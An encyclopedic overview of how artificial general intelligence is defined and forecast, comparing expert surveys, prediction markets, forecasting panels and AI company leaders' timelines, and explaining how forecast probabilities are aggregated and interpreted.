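# Timelines for artificial general intelligence, and the arguments that it may never be achieved

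## What counts as artificial general intelligence, and what is a timeline?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a program that plays chess or sorts X-rays well but can do nothing else. There is no agreed test for telling the two apart. Some computer scientists argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year already qualified as AGI. Most forecasters put AGI years or decades ahead, and a minority of researchers think nobody will ever build it. Part of this disagreement is about what machines will be able to do, but a good part of it comes from people using the term to mean different things.

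*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take over wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel. That book put more weight on learning. By its account, an AGI should be able to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was created.

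Early hopes for AI also included manual work. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots kept failing at such jobs, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions then dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Not every forecast adopted this narrower definition, which is one reason their dates are hard to compare.

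### The definitions behind the forecasts

Most published dates for AGI rest on one of a few definitions. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys thousands of published AI researchers, asks about two milestones, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labour". Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of both. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and gives its definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

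Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities for future events, defines AGI with checklists. The easier one, which the site now labels "weakly general AI", comes from its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The betting site Manifold reproduces the harder one in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a one-line definition in its charter. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by a team at Google DeepMind (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), proposes ranked levels of AGI.

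| Definition | What has to be true | Physical work? | Strict or loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Very strict |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | For any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Very strict |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercially available system beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | No | Strict |
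| General AI (Manifold's copy of the Metaculus criteria) | One unified system passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assembles a model car from instructions, scores at least 75% on every subject of a broad question set and 90% on average, and solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Yes, in one task | Strict on robotics, loose on long projects |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One unified system passes a Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, scores 90% on common-sense pronoun puzzles, reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, and explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No | Loose |
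| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Unclear | Fairly strict, but vague |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | A system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | No | Moderately loose |

(In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.)

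The choice between "every" and "most" probably matters more than anything else in the table. A system that outperformed people at 95 out of 100 tasks but failed at the other five could well meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and still fall short of HLMI. AI Impacts relaxes its "every" only a little, by asking respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

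Definitions also differ in which people a system has to outperform. Morris and colleagues compare it with adults who already have the relevant skill, so its English writing is judged only against that of literate, fluent speakers. The Forecasting Research Institute requires performance near the top of each profession. Burnell and colleagues, in the newest Google DeepMind framework, propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would test a system on ten mental faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and report what percentage of the sample it outperforms on each. This sample is easier to outperform than a panel of professionals, but because each faculty is scored separately, a high score in reasoning cannot hide a low one in learning. The framework produces a profile of scores and does not set a threshold for AGI.

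Definitions also differ on price. If a system could do an engineer's whole job at a hundred times the engineer's salary, Morris and colleagues could still call it AGI, because they require only that a system demonstrate the ability. It would exceed the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit and fail AI Impacts' requirement that machines be cheaper than people.

The survey question on full automation of labour is about when machines "could be built" for any occupation, whether or not anyone deploys them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The mistake is understandable, because a deployment requirement would explain why respondents expect full automation so much later than HLMI, by 56 years in the latest round according to Portfolio's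 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The surveyors cannot fully explain the gap, which is puzzling because an occupation is made up of tasks.

A definition of general AI can be too strict in some respects and too lenient in others, as the Metaculus checklist seems to be. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the list too demanding because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and a system could transform office work without being able to assemble a model car. It also calls the list too lenient because nothing in it tests for long, independent projects or new scientific ideas. A machine could pass all four tests and still be unable to hold down most remote jobs. The forecast date also depends on the checklist used. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI.

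Google DeepMind uses a series of levels instead of a single threshold for AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises them as running from Emerging, roughly the level of an unskilled person, through Competent and Expert to the 99th percentile, and finally to systems that outperform everyone. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals at the Emerging level. They judged that Competent AGI best fits most earlier definitions, and they put the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the levels with making it harder to shift the standard for AGI, because there is no single threshold to change, but finds no settled procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. OpenAI has also used a looser description than its charter's. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes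 AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without specifying tasks, a comparison group or a price.

### Timelines as probabilities

A forecaster's timeline gives, for each future year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. Suppose a forecaster named Maria gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2110. Her probabilities, plotted by year, form a curve that climbs from near zero, which statisticians call a cumulative distribution. Her median year is 2045 because she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then.

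A headline saying that Maria expects AGI in 2045 would slightly misstate her forecast. She gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, but thinks it is unlikely to arrive in that particular year. Her cumulative probability rises by 40 percentage points between 2030 and 2045, or just under 3 points a year, and by another 40 over the following 65 years, or about 0.6 points a year. The headline also omits her 10% chance of AGI by 2030, which may be the most important number for anyone who has to prepare for it. She could also move her 90% year from 2110 to 2055 or 2400 without changing the median.

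Real forecasts are often just as wide. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of July 2032. The middle half of the probability covered fourteen years, from November 2027 to December 2041, with a quarter falling before that range and a quarter after it.

Such a curve need not reach 100%. If Maria thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI never comes, her curve levels off at 95%. If she became more doubtful and it levelled off at 40%, she would have no median year. She would have to answer "never" if asked for the date by which AGI is as likely as not, even though she still gives it a 40% chance of arriving. She would have no average year either, because part of her probability has no date attached. The Metaculus forecast of August 2025 left 1.4% for dates beyond 2199, without separating "very late" from "never".

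Some methods leave no room for the chance that AGI never arrives. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of its arrival, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, which always rises to 100% eventually, so respondents who suspect that AGI may never come can express this only by giving very late dates.

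Many forecasts also depend on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in spring 2026 for the chance of AGI before 2100, and then for the year of arrival on the assumption that it does arrive before 2100. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. It is tempting to read 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI. The unconditional figure comes from multiplying the two answers:

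P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, given arrival before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the chance by 2050 is nearer 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability must be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which the panel reaches at some point between 2050 and 2065. This arithmetic is rough because the medians of the two questions may come from different people, but the correction certainly lowers the probability. AI Impacts sets a milder condition in its HLMI question, telling respondents to assume that scientific work continues without major negative disruption. Its forecast therefore excludes a world war or a collapse of research funding.

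### Four meanings of "never"

The probability that a forecast curve doesn't assign to any date can reflect quite different beliefs. The strongest is that AGI is impossible in principle, meaning that logic, mathematics or physics rules it out regardless of effort or method. Perpetual-motion machines are impossible in this sense because they would violate the laws of thermodynamics.

A weaker claim is that present methods cannot produce AGI. No hot-air balloon will ever reach the Moon, however much balloons improve, yet astronauts got there by rocket in 1969. Similarly, a critic who says that today's language models will never become AGI may be leaving open whether another method could succeed. In a timeline, this claim usually means a later date, since somebody may find such a method.

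AGI could also be possible but never be built, because people run out of money, lose interest, forbid it or suffer some catastrophe first. In the 1950s and 1960s, American physicists designed Project Orion, a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions, and believed it would fly. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space helped end the project, and no one has built such a ship.

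A machine might do everything somebody once required of AGI without people ever agreeing that AGI has arrived. For decades, passing the Turing test looked like a strong sign of general intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that in 2025, people who chatted for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. Researchers still went on looking for better tests.

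People do hold these beliefs separately. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 3.9% thought AGI could not be achieved, 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 22.3% said it already existed. The sample is too small to establish what the field believes, but counting the 52.4% as people who think AGI will never be achieved would badly misrepresent their view.

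A single probability can combine all of these possibilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 20% chance that the institute's condition for AGI will not be met before 2100. That 20% may include cases where AGI arrives later, perhaps in 2130, where a law of nature makes it impossible, or where a ban prevents it. It may also include cases where AGI exists but the condition is not met, because the question counts AGI as having arrived only when more than half of the institute's own panel agree that it exists.

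## When do AI researchers expect human-level AI?

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast is a 50% chance of HLMI, the milestone at which machines outdo human workers at every task, by 2042. Other researchers in the same survey answered a question about every occupation instead, and their combined forecast doesn't reach 50% until 2098. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Both dates depend on whom AI Impacts asks, how it words its questions and how it combines thousands of replies into a single year.

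### The surveys since 2012

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. In one of the early ones, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a brief questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They wanted to know how opinion was distributed, because some people expected human-level AI within a few decades and worried about it, while others ignored the subject or called it science fiction. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence, as Müller and Bostrom defined it, an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

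AI Impacts, which began its series of surveys in 2016, writes to everyone it can reach who published in leading AI conferences and journals in a given year, rather than choosing groups of experts. For the 2023 survey, it found email addresses for 20,066 authors, or 92% of those on its list. It first tested the survey on two random groups of 1,003 people, offering payment to only one group. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50.

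| Survey | Authors invited from | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two venues | 352 (response rate somewhat above 15%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | Two venues | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | Six venues | 2,052 (10%), of whom 1,580 counted | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues. Those for 2024 come from a report by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, which also gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey. The number of respondents in 2016 comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the newest round.

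The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A change in who was surveyed probably doesn't explain the shift. AI Impacts invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from those venues held similar opinions to respondents from the original two.

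Forecasts for narrower tasks hardly moved over the same period. AI Impacts included the same 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or winning a university mathematics competition. On average, the 50% date moved one year earlier, though for 11 of the tasks it moved later. This is partly because researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates could not move thirteen years earlier, as the date for human-level AI did. Still, researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about human-level AI than about the more concrete steps toward it.

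The 50% year also doesn't show how likely researchers think earlier dates are. In 2023, they gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, only four years later, and full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037.

Both milestones are stricter than AGI because they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people. A consistent forecaster should therefore give AGI at least as high a chance as HLMI of arriving by any given year, so 2042 is a late date for AGI if we take the survey at face value.

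### Why the question about jobs gives a much later date

The gap between the two dates has appeared in all four surveys and is now 56 years. It is puzzling because jobs are made up of tasks.

No researcher gave both dates. AI Impacts assigns people to questions at random, and in 2023 it had 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation. Random assignment should leave the two groups with similar opinions, so the difference between the dates probably comes from the questions.

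One possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before estimating when full automation will arrive, participants estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. AI Impacts then asks them to think of an existing occupation that will be among the last to become automatable, and to estimate when that will happen. Someone who has just tried to imagine a machine doing a midwife's job will probably give a later date than someone who goes straight to an abstract question about "every task".

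Another difference is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who fears a world war might therefore give a later date for full automation. But respondents would have to think such a disruption extremely likely for this to add half a century. Grace and colleagues mention both differences as possible causes but do not settle on either.

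In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also estimated the date in a third, indirect way, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If a researcher has worked in computer vision for ten years and thinks the field has covered a third of the distance in that time, the rest should take another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years in the HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years in the forecast for full automation. This gives some support to the earlier date, although each answer concerns only one area of AI, and HLMI would require even the slowest area to reach human level.

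The gap grew from 75 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022, then fell to 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest round. Four surveys are too few to establish a trend, but if the gap reflects confusion about the questions, that confusion may be decreasing.

Newspapers and commentators mostly quote only the HLMI date. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found evidence that it had been reported far more widely than the date for full automation, although the surveyors gave the two equal prominence. Many people who have heard that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 have probably never seen the 2116 figure.

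### Asking for a year or for a probability

Even the HLMI question has two wordings. Half of the participants give years for fixed probabilities, and the other half give probabilities for fixed years. Each participant gets the same type of wording throughout the survey.

In 2023, researchers asked for a year gave much earlier timelines than those asked for a probability, although someone with a settled timeline would give matching answers to both questions. In the raw replies, Adamczewski found that the median researcher asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away. The median researcher asked for a probability gave a 30% chance within 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years.

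AI Impacts' analysis put the 50% point 17 years after the survey for the first group (about 2040) and 34 years after it for the second (about 2057). The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two. It is unclear which wording comes closer to what researchers believe. Many of them may have no exact timeline in mind until asked, and may be influenced by the numbers in the question.

Changing the question's wording moved the forecast date by 17 years, more than the whole shift between 2022 and 2023. The wording doesn't explain that shift, because AI Impacts used the same two wordings in both years. Among respondents asked to give years, the change in the HLMI forecast was far too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0001). Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The surveys are probably a better guide to how opinion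 is changing than to when human-level AI will arrive.

### Turning the answers into one date

AI Impacts needs a full curve from each person before it can combine the two wordings, so it looks for the gamma distribution that comes closest to the three points the person supplied. In symbols, it minimises

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

where the p's are the person's probabilities and the q's are the probabilities on the fitted curve for the same years.

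A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski noticed that when the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two points and miss the third. One respondent thought the milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in five thousand. This counts as a small error in the fitting formula because 0.90 and 0.9998 are only about 0.1 apart. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and found that this made very little difference to the combined forecast.

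The next step is to combine the curves, and here the choice of method matters more. AI Impacts takes the average probability for each year:

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that researcher i gives to arrival by year t. The headline date is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%.

A few enormous answers make the average of researchers' forecasts useless. Researchers who had to say how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years.

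Adamczewski uses the median probability for each year instead of the mean. Suppose three researchers give HLMI chances of 5%, 20% and 95% of arriving by 2045. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. The optimist pulls the mean up, but the median would still be 20% if she had said 60%. In the survey data, the median curve starts below the mean curve, because in the early years most people give low probabilities and a minority give high ones. It later rises above the mean curve, once most people are nearly certain and a minority of doubters hold the mean down.

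A third method, which some statisticians favour, converts probabilities into odds and takes their geometric mean. This gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely changes, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean drops to about 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use this method here because in almost every year some of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the whole result 0%.

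He also combined the HLMI and full-automation answers into one forecast because he considered the two questions nearly the same. The table shows the 2023 survey's results under the different treatments.

| Treatment of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation only, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
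| Both questions together, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's calculation puts full automation at 2110, while the published paper has 2116.)

The same survey can therefore give a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. The 2073 date is not clearly more accurate than the other two. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. If participants thought the two questions were about different events, a combined date would not be a forecast of either event.

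Adamczewski is much more confident that any summary should show how far researchers disagree. When he combined the questions, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. When asked about full automation alone, one large group put the chance by 2080 and 2100 near zero and another put it near certainty, so the average for those years is a figure that few researchers gave. He would prefer to leave out the year by which the chance reaches 50% and say that researchers think automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103.

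### Who answered, and how long ago

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not take part, and about 90% did not in 2024. If their expectations differ from those of the researchers who replied, the published dates could differ noticeably from what the whole group expects.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends its method. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys suggesting that a response rate of around 10% is normal when 20,000 people are invited. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views on AI risk had little reason to reply more often than others. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey.

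Grace's most persuasive check on whether respondents were representative concerns extinction risk, where people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everybody else. She does not report the same check for the dates, so it is only indirect evidence that they are representative. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee and expected HLMI earlier, so a perfectly representative survey would probably have produced a slightly earlier date. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part.

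A more serious gap concerns the companies that build the most advanced systems. AI Impacts finds participants through published papers, and these companies have been publishing less at the venues it uses. According to Portfolio, the surveyors think researchers at these companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample. These researchers may have seen unreleased systems, which would make their opinions more valuable than most, but they also have money and reputation invested in rapid progress, which is a reason to discount what they say. Including them would probably make the predicted date earlier, but nobody knows by how much, or whether the new date would be more accurate.

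The 2024 results were 21 months old when they came out, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, still treated the 2023 figure of 2047 as the most recent. The HLMI date had moved by 13 years in the roughly 15 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2042 date is therefore best read as what researchers thought at the end of 2024, and their estimates could easily have shifted substantially again since then.

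Even an up-to-date survey with a perfect response rate would have a basic weakness, because the participants are experts in building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting it. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the predictions as a reliable guide. Grace recommends reading the numbers as rough estimates, and argues that they are still worth having because governments have to act on some guess about the future.

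### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

A more recent Cybernews poll surveyed 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech reports that the poll defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This is a much lower bar than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and cost, and requires only "a wide range" of tasks rather than "every task".

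Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Only four people (3.9%) said that it cannot be achieved.

Of the 103 people, 68 said that AGI exists or will exist within five years, and 54 said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 must have said both. Those people evidently did not think that needing a breakthrough meant a long wait, and some may have thought that the breakthrough had already happened.

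The poll is weak evidence of what AI researchers think. Even if the 103 participants were a random sample of AI researchers, the usual margin of error would put the share who think AGI exists between about 14% and 30%, and the share who think it impossible between about 1% and 10%. The sample was probably not random. Playtech does not report how many people Cybernews invited or how it found them, and anyone who had contributed to an AI paper could qualify, even if the paper had not passed peer review. Nearly 44% of participants were from Europe and only 21% from North America, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

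The difference between the poll and AI Impacts' 2042 also doesn't show that researchers' timelines have shortened sharply since 2024, because the definition, the participants and the form of the question all changed. The poll is more useful for letting people answer that AGI is already here or that it is impossible, options AI Impacts did not offer. Nearly six times as many people chose "already here" as chose "impossible".

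## When do forecasters and AI company leaders expect it?

Company leaders and most forecasters expect AGI earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys do. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted it would arrive in 2028 or 2029. The latest Metaculus median for general AI is November 2030. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious, giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 even on the assumption that it arrives this century. All of these forecasts use different definitions, but that probably explains only a few years of the gap.

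### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute questions its panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts chosen from industry, academia and other fields. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. Many of the experts do not build AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts in an earlier round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

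Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster gave a median year of 2047, slightly earlier than the median expert did. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

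The two groups came within three years of each other, though superforecasters used to be far more doubtful. 80,000 Hours describes a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The 2026 panel's superforecasters gave about 40% by 2047. The comparison is loose because the 2022 survey used the Metaculus criteria, which include a robotics task.

The panel also expects more from AI than it did a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

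### Why the Metaculus dates moved later and then earlier

In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus was that general AI was about 50 years away. The median fell to about five years by February 2025, rose through the rest of that year and fell again in 2026.

| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
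| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The January 2026 figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), and the March figure from a page stored by Longterm Wiki. The rest come from saved copies of Metaculus pages.

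The forecast date for the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, stayed almost exactly two years away during 2025, moving ten months later in the ten months between the first two readings. The general AI forecast slipped much more, by over three and a half years between February 2025 and January 2026.

80,000 Hours traces the swing to "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the first ones in late 2024. Companies trained them heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. Many people hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly didn't.

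A second disappointment was that more than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving the models longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute is practical, but the world doesn't have enough chips to make the same proportional jump again for everyday use. People also noticed that the models were changing most workplaces much less than they had expected from the demonstrations, and that the models didn't learn on the job as a new employee does.

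The mood reversed in early 2026. On the same day in February, Anthropic and OpenAI released major models that were much better at programming and at long tasks without supervision. Programmers began to report that AI was transforming their work. 80,000 Hours doubts that this proves progress had sped up, because the models may have been improving steadily and just become useful enough for people to adopt them. It expects opinion to swing too far in both directions.

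The latest Metaculus forecast for general AI is also narrower than the one from October 2025. The middle half of its probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a span of less than nine years, down from almost seventeen.

Individual forecasters' dates shifted in the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two forecasts with similar definitions. Most of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, including Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd, of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

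These forecasters are evidently reacting to the same news, and probably to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had chosen a date independently. The FutureSearch comparison also notes that its author could guess which way his own forecast would move next, but a forecast should already include any change the forecaster can predict.

### Two small forecasting teams

Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record on near-term questions, met on 21 January 2023 to estimate when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a machine that can pass a Turing test in which hostile judges compare it with a person who has better general knowledge than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The definition requires no robotics, and Samotsvety (2023) told its members to follow the spirit of it rather than the letter.

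On average, the eight participants gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their average dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 2026, 2041 and 2164. The 2164 date is misleading because it averages only six answers. The other two participants gave no year because they put the chance of AGI ever arriving between 80% and 90%, as some other catastrophe might come first.

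The team made this forecast before OpenAI released GPT-4. Its members already expected AGI sooner than they had in the previous round, when they gave a 32% chance of it arriving by late 2042.

In 2026 Sentinel, another forecasting team, estimated when a system would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which is a higher bar than AGI. Its forecasters assumed that no government or company would deliberately slow AI down and that no catastrophe would intervene. Their individual medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The most confident forecaster gave a 10% chance by October 2027, while at least one could not name a year by which the chance would reach 90%.

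### How Hassabis's date moved

Hassabis has given enough public dates to show how quickly one well-informed person's expectations can change.

| When he spoke | What he said | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| May 2026 | 2029 or 2030 | 2029–2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

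The latest date that Hassabis considered likely moved seven years earlier in the nine months to October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of his growing confidence to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. But his October forecast is close to the one he gave in early 2025, before the winter when he and many others became more cautious.

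His definition may have changed too. At Davos in January 2026, he said AGI would need every human cognitive ability, including the creativity to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as the physical skill of elite athletes. He thought current systems were "nowhere near" this. The October report includes no definition. If he still meant the same thing, he was predicting a machine with all these abilities by 2029.

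Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, treats the Davos interview as contradicting a talk at Stanford a few months later, where Hassabis said "2030 plus or minus a year". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI methods, sides with the January interview. However, Hassabis may have changed his mind between the two, and other forecasters were moving their dates earlier in the same months. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has also acknowledged that his urgent language was partly meant to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously.

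Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, avoids some of this confusion by giving separate dates for separate definitions. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that his "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while "full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in September 2026 he was still comfortable with the 2028 forecast and thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, as some executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had done.

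### Other company leaders, commentators and sceptics

Most other public dates come with a vague definition or none.

| Who | When | Forecast | What has to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | 2025 or 2026 | AI "smarter than the smartest human" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | "A country of geniuses in a data centre" |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | 2025 | About ten years away | AI that can replicate a human worker |
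| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | By 2028 | "Superintelligence", with no definition reported |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Later in 2026 | Inside OpenAI by the end of 2026 | AGI, with no definition reported |
| Gary Marcus | May 2026 | Not this decade | Every human cognitive ability, plus physical skill |
| *State of AI Report 2026* | October 2026 | 2027 | AGI, with no definition |

Musk made his two-year forecast in 2024, so his deadline is the end of 2026, but NDTV's summary mistakenly counts the two years from May 2026, when it was published. The summary also includes Altman's February forecast and reports that Amodei expects AI to be better than humans at almost everything not long after 2027. Altman's end-of-2026 date, in ZN.UA's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* (2026), is for a system that OpenAI might have internally, which outsiders could not easily check.

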